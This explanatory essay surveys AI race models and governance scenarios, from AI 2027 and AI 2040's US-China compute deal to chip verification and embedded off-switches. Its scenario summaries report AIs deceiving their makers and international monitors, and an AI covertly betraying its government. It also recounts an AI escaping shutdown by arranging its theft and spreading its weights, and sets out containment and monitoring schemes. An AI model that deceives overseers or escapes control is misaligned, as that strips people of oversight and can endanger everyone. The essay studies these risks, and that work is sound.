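Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others pick. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, then

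chance of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × number of teams)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Adding teams raises the risk because a team's lack of precautions only matters if it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often. It therefore gives less weight to the danger when it decides whether to cut corners. A higher μ lowers the risk, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

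Knowledge usually makes matters worse. With μ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take fewer precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team also takes fewer precautions if the runner-up is close behind. But if enmity is low and skill matters little, making capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own. And if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took few precautions. With the importance of skill (μ) at 6 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

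The finding about knowledge depends on two strong assumptions in Armstrong and his colleagues' model. The first is that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), and found that public information is safer than private information unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. The second is that teams choose their safety level only once, so they can't respond when a rival slows down. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, which is why prompt information helps them cooperate. Information about rivals therefore seems more useful once there is an agreement, or at least a real prospect of one.

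The number of firms also matters in more recent models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical number of firms, they all race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it might as well try to win. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* adds that if one firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

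Gan is less hopeful about restraint by one company. In his model, rivals respond by slowing down only partly, and risk falls much less than under a common rule. The takeoff is also shorter when more labs compete. It takes about 28 months with two racing labs, 18 with three, and about 15 with four or five, whereas three labs under a common rule would take 69. A slow takeoff may therefore speed up if it attracts more competitors.

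These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months, and a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In his model, coordinated labs would spend only 0.06% of their compute on capability research, which is hard to imagine in practice. The spread of research would help in this model if every lab published its findings immediately, because none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Real open releases come with a delay and leave some research private, so they remove only part of the incentive to race.

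### Is it safer to start early?

If coordination gets harder as developers multiply, it may be better for takeoff to begin while there are still few of them. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 post, reconstructs this argument from statements by OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, though its two authors did not fully accept it themselves. Altman had written that many at the company thought this the safest combination. The argument has four premises:

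- A slow takeoff without sudden jumps is safer than a fast, jumpy one.
- Such a takeoff is more likely if it starts soon.
- Time during the takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can study very powerful systems and governments can respond to real ones.
- People can get through such a takeoff safely, for instance by using each generation of AI to help align the next.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, for which the post gives two reasons. One is that in 2023 there were only a handful of frontier labs, all Western and most of them openly concerned about safety. The other is compute overhang, a stock of chips that developers could suddenly put to use. If software research paused while chip production continued, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended.

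Developers have much more control over when they release a model than over the speed of takeoff. One commenter on the post said that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. If the technology allows a fast one, hurrying just leaves less time. Another commenter noted that governments could prevent an overhang by restraining chip factories, which rely on a fragile supply chain in several countries. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* contradicts the second premise, suggesting that takeoff would probably be slower if AI fully automated its own research only around 2045. But in that scenario China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, so coordination might still be harder.

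Another comment gives a way to compare time before takeoff with time during it. If pausing now adds six months before takeoff but removes three months during it, which is a rough guess, the pause is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months before it. One commenter thought that, for alignment research, a month during takeoff was worth ten months before it. Even then, the argument for hurrying fails if starting sooner doesn't lengthen the takeoff.

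The part of the argument about coordination is also weaker now. Chinese developers are months behind the frontier, so an agreement among Western labs would no longer include everyone who could soon catch up.

### Can defenders keep up?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sees the spread of AI more favourably in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today. In the version that ends in human extinction, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, yet in 2030 an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Buterin thinks a world with such medicine would also have much better protection against disease.

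He estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles from spreading. In cybersecurity, he expects that developers will eventually use AI to find the serious flaws in their software before releasing it. People could also rely on AI loyal to them to resist manipulation by a more capable system. These defences wouldn't have to be perfect, since an AI might not attack if there were a good chance that the attack would partly fail.

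For this to work, the leading AI must not control every police force and army, be able to hack every other country's defences at once, or persuade people that they don't need defending. All three conditions are easier to meet if other developers are close behind. Buterin therefore worries about efforts to build a single dominant AI, and about blanket opposition to open models. He calls his arguments speculative, and he still wants to slow down superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

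The criticism of the scenario is fair, but a defence that exists still has to be installed. Buterin replies that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and filters in buildings. That requires the second-strongest AI to be nearly as capable, which is much more likely in a slow takeoff. Owners and governments must also let it do the work. Attackers may need less cooperation. For example, GLM-5.3 built working attacks from published Firefox fixes.

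The balance between attack and defence also determines how many parties must comply for an agreement to hold. If defence is strong enough for the others to withstand one cheat, an agreement among eight parties can survive with seven complying. If each party independently has a 90% chance of complying for a year, the chance that at least seven do so is 81%, compared with 43% for all eight.

If Buterin is wrong and attack is much easier than defence, one developer cheating may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Every developer that reaches a dangerous capability adds to the risk, even if most are careful. An agreement would have to cover all of them and restrict open releases, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Governments would also need to agree before the followers caught up, so the time available would be closer to the capability lag than to the full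 length of the takeoff.

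## Which scenarios assume coordinated developers, and why?

Most of the best-known AI scenarios assume a race. Coordinated developers, meaning leading AI companies that keep to shared limits or accept shared monitoring, appear mainly in scenarios that recommend a course of action. In the other scenarios, governments either cooperate too late to slow the takeoff or don't cooperate at all.

The table below compares the main scenarios. The race and slowdown endings come from *AI 2027*. The next four rows come from *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) Technical Governance Team. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rival states deter each other by threatening sabotage. The last row covers the five futures in the Centre for Future Generations'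 *The future of AI*.

| Scenario | Who coordinates | Who monitors | What triggers it | Do its authors predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race ending | The US and China, in a deal that their AIs propose (2029) | International monitors, whom the AIs deceive | An arms build-up | Yes, as the more plausible of the two endings |
| Slowdown ending | American companies, under government pressure (2027), then the US and China (2028) | A committee of officials and executives, then international monitors | Signs that the leading AI is deceiving its makers, then an arms race | No, it is their likeliest route to a good outcome |
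| Off Switch and Halt | Governments worldwide | Governments, by tracking chips and their use | Enough political will | No, they recommend it |
| US National Project | American developers, under government direction | The US government | Fear that China or terrorists will get powerful AI | They think it fairly likely and oppose it |
| Light-Touch | Nobody | Mostly the companies themselves | Present policy continues | Only for the short term, and they oppose it |
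| Threat of Sabotage | Nobody, though the US and China restrain each other | Each country watches the other | Fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage | They think it fairly likely and oppose it |
| Mutual assured AI malfunction | Nobody, though rival states restrain each other | Intelligence agencies, helped by openness about data centres | One state's bid for dominance | They think it already exists and want to maintain it |
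| Five possible futures | Depends on the future | Depends on the future | Depends on the future | No, they are for testing policies |

In the first seven rows, governments agree to stop before anyone builds superintelligence only in the Halt. *AI 2040: Plan A* contains an early agreement too, and it is also a recommendation.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

Both endings of *AI 2027* share the same events up to October 2027. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads the field and uses its own models to speed up its research. China pools its AI research around a fictional company called DeepCent and steals one of OpenBrain's models. By September, OpenBrain has a superhuman AI researcher called Agent-4, which has developed its own goals and plans to pass them to its successor. The safety team finds inconclusive evidence of this, and a whistleblower leaks it to the press. A joint committee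 of company leaders and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. In November, China's leader, who fears both American dominance and uncontrollable AI, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. The President turns him down because the United States is winning. Both countries then build robot factories and new weapons. In 2029 they agree to replace their AIs, under international monitoring, with a single one that the two AIs design together. But both AIs are misaligned, meaning that they have goals their makers never intended. The new AI is misaligned too, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

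In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. OpenBrain replaces it with a less capable model whose reasoning people can read, and loses its lead over DeepCent. Meanwhile, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AI projects of five American rivals and sell OpenBrain most of their chips. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The rivals' leaders don't fight the merger in court, because they get a share of power in the combined company.

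The US and China still fail to agree on a slowdown. In December their diplomats consider a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate, but neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither fully trusts the monitoring technology. In February 2028 OpenBrain's AI lists a compromise with China among the President's options, but the President chooses to win outright. American cyberattacks slow DeepCent's progress by about 25% at first and later by 40%. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April, seven months after Agent-4 appeared. The two countries' AIs negotiate the treaty three months later, but the Chinese AI is misaligned and secretly betrays its government.

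Both endings contain a deal between the US and China, but neither deal slows the takeoff. Both deals also rely on enforcement that wasn't possible earlier. The two countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can only run an AI bound to uphold the treaty. Once enough chips are running it, a government that broke the treaty would have to fight its own machines. As Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge, this requires a reliable way to align a superintelligence. A treaty of this kind therefore can't give researchers time to find one.

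In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP), Lifland says the scenario has two endings because he and his colleagues wanted to show what success might look like and which decisions would lead to it. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem too sure of it. They tried to write a longer slowdown that would still end well if alignment took more than two or three months, but they couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. In the published slowdown ending, a few extra months happen to be enough, and Lifland agrees that humanity gets luckier than it should.

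MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an April 2025 review that gives only its author's views, is harsher. The reviewer thinks that only the race ending is realistic and that the slowdown relies on "wildly optimistic miracles", such as Donald Trump and Xi Jinping taking misalignment seriously. The reviewer expects leaders who are used to managing people to ask for better oversight rather than a different kind of AI. In the reviewer's view, if one country rolled back its models, the other would overtake it, and if both paused, people who opposed the pause would take models to other countries and start again. The reviewer also expects both governments to secretly continue their research during a pause, and thinks only a global moratorium would be likely to work.

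The scenario already allows for some of this. OpenBrain loses its lead when it rolls back, and recovers it only because it has five times as much compute as DeepCent. The doubts about cheating and third countries apply more to a real pause than to this ending, in which the two countries never pause.

The reviewer also thinks Agent-4 would foresee its shutdown and escape first. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores that possibility. Before OpenBrain can shut it down, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Later it spreads its weights across the internet and offers to help dozens of governments. The US seriously considers a pause with China for the first time, but the technology to verify one isn't ready, so the US first has to fund that technology.

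### A halt, a race or a threat

MIRI's Technical Governance Team wants a worldwide halt on frontier AI development, possibly lasting decades. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, it accepts that there currently isn't enough political will for a halt. For now, it asks for an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt development if governments later decide to. The world could reach a halt directly or through one of the other three scenarios, all of which the team considers reckless.

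In the US National Project, the American government takes charge of AI development, keeps the technology from China and races to superintelligence, hoping to gain a decisive advantage over every other country. In Light-Touch, private companies keep racing with little interference, much as they do now. The team doesn't think this can last, because governments will step in once AI matters enough to national security.

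It rates the dangers of each scenario as follows:

| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the team's own judgement and follow mostly from how it describes each scenario. The Halt gets good ratings partly because the team describes a halt that works. The team lists the difficulty of achieving one separately, among the drawbacks.

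In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, AI development would slow without an agreement because the US and China would each threaten to disrupt any project that looked dangerous. For the threat to work, each would have to detect and disrupt such a project before its rival gained a decisive advantage, which is much harder if takeoff lasts months rather than years. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for the other superpower to monitor the projects.

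Hendrycks and colleagues are more confident about deterrence. They think it is relatively easy to sabotage a large AI project, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, so rival states can already deter each other. They also argue that voluntary pauses by companies can't end the race. But to keep deterrence stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see what goes on inside them. These measures require a lot of coordination, even though the system is based on threats. MIRI's team thinks the arrangement might eventually look much like an off switch.

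*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that deterrence might slow AI for a while but probably wouldn't stop it permanently, and that the threats could lead to military escalation. Kokotajlo and colleagues also seem to expect less from sabotage. In their slowdown ending, months of American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by less than half, and it still builds a superhuman AI.

*The future of AI* describes five futures, ranging from a new "AI winter", a period of disappointment and falling investment, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The Centre for Future Generations gives each one a year-by-year story with several possible endings, and uses them to find the decisions policymakers will face. It also hopes to expose problems such as a lack of international coordination.

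### Why good endings tend to include coordination

People who expect a fast takeoff and think alignment is hard see few ways for things to go well without coordination. MIRI's team thinks aligning advanced AI may take decades, far longer than any developer's lead, so *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls a halt the most credible way to avoid human extinction. Lifland and his colleagues faced the same problem when they tried to write a safer slowdown. A longer delay would have made the technical part of the story more believable, but it required more cooperation than they thought likely.

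Coordination can be common in good endings even if it is unlikely to happen. For example, a forecaster might give coordination a 10% chance, and a good ending a 70% chance with coordination and a 5% chance without it. The total chance of a good ending is then 11.5%, made up of 7% with coordination and 4.5% without, so 61% of good endings involve coordination. If the chance of a good ending without coordination were 60% instead of 5%, only about 11% of good endings would involve coordination. A forecaster who thinks alignment is easy therefore has much less reason to include a treaty in a hopeful scenario.

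Other scenarios include coordination because their authors are arguing for it. In October 2025, AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* announced that the group's next big scenario would be about what the US government should do. That scenario became *AI 2040*, which includes a US-China deal. Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world was "currently on track for this really scary status quo", so he evidently doesn't see the deal as the default.

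Some people also worry that stories about a race will help cause one. The reviewer for MIRI agrees that it is important not to assume countries can't make binding agreements, but thinks a prediction should still describe what its author expects.

### One company instead of a dozen

Scenarios probably also assume coordination partly because a story with one leading company or consortium is much easier to write than one with a dozen rivals. If each developer can either race or slow down, two developers give four combinations at every decision point, while twelve give 4,096.

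*AI 2027* follows one American company, OpenBrain, and one Chinese company, and puts the other American companies months behind OpenBrain. MIRI's reviewer calls this "very wrong" and thinks the leading American companies are close together and will stay that way, because ideas spread so easily between them. The reviewer also considers competition between them a large part of what makes AI dangerous. The reviewer objects less to the single Chinese company, since China's government seems more likely to centralise its efforts.

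By early 2026 the AI Futures Project accepted that several American companies were competing for the lead. In its variant of the scenario, three companies are a month apart. The variant changes only a few of the original assumptions, so that the effect of each change is easier to see. Two of the companies merge in October 2027, and the President then gives the merged company most of the third one's compute, which leaves one main developer. This may be realistic, since a government can oversee one company more easily than three, but it means the scenario never tests whether three independent companies could keep to an agreement.

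### Counting chips

A scenario about an agreement to slow down would have little value if nobody could check compliance, and chips offer a way to do that. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium, because the countries that secured uranium could use it to enforce rules and limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Much AI chip production depends on Taiwan. MIRI's team adds that training a frontier model currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes the project hard to hide, though this could change.

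Kokotajlo and colleagues describe several ways to check that the US and China are keeping an agreement. The simplest is for both countries to switch their AI chips off and let inspectors confirm it. This is reliable, but it also stops all the useful work the chips could do. A more flexible method is to seal each chip in a tamper-resistant box with a device that reports whether the chip is doing forbidden work. Each country would help design the other's devices and inspect them regularly. Spies and satellites could look for secret data centres, but a country with good security might be able to fool them.

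Both countries would probably hide some chips anyway. The same paper estimates that a secret cluster with 5% of the original compute could do research at roughly 5% of the original speed, so work that once took three months would take five years. Both sides might tolerate such clusters during a short pause. A long pause would favor whichever country was better at smuggling and spying, and improved algorithms would let a small cluster do more.

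This makes monitoring conceivable, which is enough for a scenario, but it doesn't give either government a reason to sign an agreement. Kokotajlo and colleagues regard politics as the main obstacle. In their slowdown ending, the December talks fail even though engineers in both countries think the checks would probably work.

### Testing a plan by writing it out

A scenario can also show where a plan would fail, a use the AI Futures Project calls "scenario scrutiny". Whoever proposes a policy writes down, step by step, what would happen next and checks at each step whether everyone involved is acting in their own interests. Treaties need particular attention because countries that would otherwise be racing will probably look for ways out of them.

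While writing its next scenario, the group found a gap in its own plan. It wanted the US and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which didn't exist yet. So it added a crash programme earlier in the plot to develop this technology. The discovery also changed which policies it wanted governments to prioritise now.

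The group had already decided that there should be an agreement, and it worked backward to what would have to come first. It wrote *AI 2027* in nearly the opposite way, forward from the present. Working backward is a good way to find a missing step in a plan, but it provides little evidence about whether the US and China would follow the plan.

Some proposals fail the test completely. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a law making AI companies liable for the harm they cause. In its scenario, OpenBrain has to choose in autumn 2027 between using an AI that may be misaligned and losing its lead to China, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to change that choice. The group accepts that the law might help with other problems, such as misuse, but thinks many people who worry about races and misalignment suggest policies that wouldn't affect either.

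The group lists several drawbacks of its method. A story has to follow one path, so it's hard to show that an event has a 38% chance, and readers may argue about details that don't matter. People also tend to think an event is more likely if they can easily imagine it, so someone who has spent months working out the details of a treaty may become too confident that it will happen.

A commenter on the post doubts that it makes sense to ask whether leaders such as Trump are following their incentives, because they may act on ego or impulse. Such a leader could sign or wreck a treaty regardless of whether it passes that incentive test.

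### Forecasts without the politics

The AI Futures Project writes about politics at length in its stories but leaves it out of its numerical forecasts. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* clarified that the group's dates assume progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible".

*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), takes a similar approach. It combines six major uncertainties into five scenarios and leaves out any action by the UK government. Officials can then add a policy to each scenario and think through what would change. The scenarios would be much less useful for choosing a government response if they already included one.

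Leaving politics out also lets people who know about chips and AI research make forecasts without guessing what presidents will do. But it makes the results easy to misread, especially if governments are more likely to step in when progress is fast.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the technology allows a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. If it does, governments are alarmed by the rapid progress and stop it half the time. If progress is slower, they do nothing. Three similar questions then have different answers:

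| Question | Chance |
|---|---|
| Would an SAR arrive in 2027 if everyone went as fast as possible? | 50% |
| Will an SAR arrive in 2027, if governments turn out not to step in? | 33% |
| Will an SAR arrive in 2027? | 25% |

The second figure is lower than the first because governments stop half of the fast cases and none of the slow ones. That leaves a 25% chance of fast progress and a 50% chance of slow progress, so an SAR arrives in a third of the remaining cases. The group's November forecast, which assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, could be an answer to either of the first two questions. A forecaster answering the third would also have to estimate how governments respond to fast progress.

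## How would the US-China deal in AI 2040 work?

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed scenario in which governments respond to fast AI progress by agreeing to slow it down. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains its rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In the scenario, the US government makes only good choices, while every other government follows its own interests, even if that means obstructing the US. The deal also has to work even if each side tries as hard as it can to cheat.

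### From 2027 to 2040

According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, the scenario begins with Congress passing a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. AI then dominates the 2028 presidential election. If governments did nothing more after that, superintelligence would arrive in about 2030.

The US president proposes a deal in 2029, and China accepts. Chinese leaders fear unemployment, unrest, AI that nobody can control, and what the US might do to them if it reached superintelligence first. Both countries declare their chips and stop training new models while they install monitoring equipment, but people can keep using existing models. By the end of the year, most of the world has joined the arrangement, now called the Consortium.

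Research restarts in 2030, in public and at a controlled pace. In 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field, and the Consortium holds it there for several years. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment, medicine and most other problems during the pause. As AI takes over people's jobs, fees on chips and robots pay for a dividend to every American adult, starting at $45,000 in 2032. In 2040, once regulators trust the AIs enough, development resumes and leads to superintelligence.

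Kokotajlo treats these dates as flexible. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says ten years was a round number close to the best length in the group's modelling. He says governments should wait longer if alignment is going badly, and might move faster if it is going well and the deal is about to collapse.

### The other plans

The scenario also describes what would happen if the president chose differently in 2029. The letters come from labels the group already used internally, according to AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. The estimates below are Lifland's medians, as Hamamoto reports them. Takeoff here means the period from an automated coder to AI capable of taking over the world.

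| Plan | What happens | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | The US and China agree on limits and check each other | 6 years | 72% |
| B: sabotage | The US attacks China's AI projects and spends the longer lead on safety | 2 years with cyberattacks, 3 with physical attacks | 50% |
| C+: domestic regulation | The US slows its own companies without a deal or sabotage | 1.5 years | 45% |
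| C: burn the lead | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% |
| D: race | Companies go at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 1 year | 25% |
| S: shutdown | Governments halt frontier development for at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. His co-authors disagree with one another about how dangerous the race would be. Under Plan D, Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover and Greenblatt gives 55%. Still, the five authors who gave odds consider Plan D the most likely path and give Plan A only a 3 to 15% chance.

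The group rejects Plan B mainly because it could start a war, and because a government might carry out the sabotage and then skip the slowdown. Plan C gives safety researchers a few extra months, which the group thinks is too little. Plan S is the closest rival to Plan A, and the group says it might be better. It is simpler, so inexperienced regulators would have fewer chances to make mistakes. But the group expects a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so, after researchers had spent those years studying only weaker AI. Anyone who thinks the US and China could sustain a halt for several decades has good reason to prefer Plan S, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to it if he thought so too.

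### Finding the chips

The deal begins with joint control of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides track the chips as they leave the factories. Astral Codex Ten treats this as the easy part, since the companies are all in the US, China or countries they strongly influence, and some sales restrictions already exist.

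The next step is an inventory of the chips already in use. It starts with companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of AI compute. Within a year it covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's supply, or about 2,800 H100s. Chip makers declare their sales and buyers declare their purchases, so analysts can compare the two lists. According to Hamamoto, about 1% of sales can't be traced to a final location, mostly because of smuggling and discarded chips. Satellite images reveal half of the untraced chips, and the governments offer money and an amnesty for the rest.

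Alexander says the inventory would find about 98.5% of existing chips, while in the scenario each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Both figures could leave many chips unaccounted for. If 2,800 H100s are 0.001% of the world's supply, then 1.5% is about 4 million H100s.

Chip smuggling could prevent a deal even if both governments wanted one. Kokotajlo points out that if the Chinese government doesn't know where the chips smuggled into China are, it can't prove that it isn't hiding them. He therefore thinks the US should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

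### Checking what the chips are doing

The chips then go into licensed data centres that the other country can inspect. During the 2029 pause, each side fits the other's existing data centres with devices that let the centres serve customers but not train new models. New data centres have monitoring built in.

The hard part is checking a rival's calculations without trusting its chips or stealing its secrets. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sketches one way to do it. Taps on the data centre's network record the traffic between machines. A simple device turns each record into a hash, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the record later. Checkers then repeat some of the recorded work on computers with no outside connection and compare the results. The two countries have to trust only the small devices that make and compare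 the fingerprints, and these can be kept simple enough to inspect thoroughly.

Alexander thinks this technology is one to two years away. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is slightly more cautious. It finds that with serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years, without any speculative advances. One possible scheme would need special hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where the checks could run without exposing private data.

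The monitoring equipment does not exist yet. Kokotajlo estimates that the first generation would cost several billion dollars, and that monitoring would then add between 0.1 and 1% to the price of each new data centre. If leaders signed a deal before the equipment was ready, they could keep the chips switched off until it was, which he thinks would take 6 to 18 months with a crash programme. Preparing early would spare the economy this long and expensive interruption, and a president would find a cheaper deal easier to accept.

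### Open research and a rising ceiling

Under the scenario's "total research transparency", companies publish almost everything about how they train AI, including their algorithms and a running log of what their research data centres are doing. Customers' conversations stay private, and the trained models stay secret so that terrorists can't download one and remove its safeguards.

Kokotajlo pushed for this against co-authors who thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He argues that if an auditor visits once a month, a company has a month between visits to do something reckless. A small team of officials might also mistake dangerous work for harmless alignment research. Rival companies would have the expertise to spot the difference and a reason to complain. But he told 80,000 Hours that this is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen.

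Publication also lets followers catch up, which weakens the incentive to race, as in Gan's model. The scenario also relies on each country to regulate its own companies, and on both to raise the permitted level of capability at the same time and rate.

Companies reach each new level mainly by using more compute, since the Consortium discourages new algorithms. A government can switch off a data centre, but it can't make people forget an algorithm, and a hidden project could copy one easily. Extra compute also lets companies use safer methods that need more of it. Kokotajlo's example is AI that reasons in readable text instead of a more efficient form that people can't follow. Even if this needed ten times as much compute, a year or two of growth would provide it.

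The ceiling stops rising in 2035 because the safety measures only work up to a certain level of AI capability. The AIs run inside guarded data centres, AIs from other companies and countries monitor them, and the outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Astral Codex Ten says these measures could contain even a misaligned AI as capable as the best humans, but not a superintelligence.

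### Mutually assured compute destruction

More compute makes the slowdown safer while it lasts and more dangerous if it ends suddenly. Davidson makes this point in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, which compares the new data centres to flammable buildings put up beside a fire. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes a software-driven takeoff about five times as fast, so

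speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ of the growth in compute)

In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The last column below shows how long a takeoff would last, assuming one in 2030 would have taken a year.

| Year the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1x | 1x | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100x | 25x | 2 weeks |
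| 2040 | 10,000x | 625x | 14 hours |

The bottom row is probably too extreme, because some research steps have to happen one after another no matter how many chips are available. But even a takeoff of a few months would leave governments little time to respond.

The scenario lets each side destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal. One method is a chip that stops working unless the rival country keeps sending it a coded message. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a possible design, with thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip. Every block checks for a valid licence, and a fresh random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. To disable the switch, someone would have to defeat a very large number of blocks.

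The other method is to build each country's new data centres near the other country. The US builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could quickly seize the data centres near it, so nobody would have to fire missiles at, for example, a data centre outside Washington. The owners would wreck their chips before the soldiers arrived. Kokotajlo is open to other hosts and thinks countries would volunteer in return for money or influence.

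Each country also keeps some compute in "cold storage", where its rival can't destroy it. The amount is about as much as the country had before the deal. According to Forethought, the US has 35% of the world's compute by 2040 and China has 20%, but their shares of the cold storage are 80% and 8%. After mutual destruction, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the US to having a tenth as much. China would therefore have a strong reason to keep the deal, but also a strong reason not to carry out its threat if the US broke the deal.

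### Would either side carry out the threat?

Davidson thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is a reason to doubt that the deal would be enforced. Under nuclear deterrence, neither side strikes first because the other would strike back. In *AI 2040*, the same fear would discourage a country from destroying a cheat's data centres, because the cheat could destroy that country's data centres in return. The country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to keep the cheat from rebuilding, and by the mid-2030s that would mean destroying most of the cheat's physical economy. The cheat might also have already copied its new AI somewhere else.

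Kokotajlo replies that the losses should be enormous, because otherwise governments would threaten each other's data centres over tariffs. He thinks a government would accept those losses if a rival's project looked frightening enough. If the project didn't look that frightening, the danger would probably be lower, and the world would still have had several extra years to prepare.

This works best for disputes that develop slowly. In a two-week takeoff, a government that spent a few days deliberating might be too late, and Davidson expects presidents to hesitate when acting means immediate economic ruin. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically if they detect a violation. That would prevent hesitation, but one false alarm could wreck much of the world economy.

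False alarms matter because the deal has no warning sign as clear as a missile launch. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay from 2026, points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because both sides can see a launch and know that the other can see it too. The sign of a dangerous takeoff might instead be a disputed judgement by a panel of experts. Leaders might also fear that a rival would use the switch for unrelated reasons, for instance because its own economy depended less on AI.

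Public research logs would reveal an unexpected training run almost immediately. But they wouldn't show how dangerous the run was, and a determined cheater would try to falsify them, perhaps using millions of expert-level AIs.

Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, which is to ban new chips and data centres and let software improve slowly. If the deal broke down, there would then be no huge stock of compute. However, software is easier for hidden projects to copy, and the resulting AIs might be harder to understand. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, and neither he nor Davidson claims to know which version is safer. Davidson's best argument is that it would be easier to change course later, because governments could resume construction but would be very reluctant to demolish trillions of dollars' worth of new data centres.

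### Hidden projects and the time limit

A country could also cheat by collecting undeclared chips in a secret data centre and copying the algorithms that everyone else publishes. The plan depends on keeping such projects small enough that the open projects stay ahead, even if some are never found. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate that a country that hid 1.5% of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

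That estimate depends on how much compute takeoff requires. Kokotajlo argues that if a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years with 1% of the compute, the leading companies could do it in a few months with the rest, and the present race is even more dangerous than it looks. If compute is a serious bottleneck, takeoff is slower and small hidden projects matter less. A slow takeoff would therefore give people more time and make the deal easier to enforce, while a fast one would make the deal more urgent but require inspectors to find nearly every chip.

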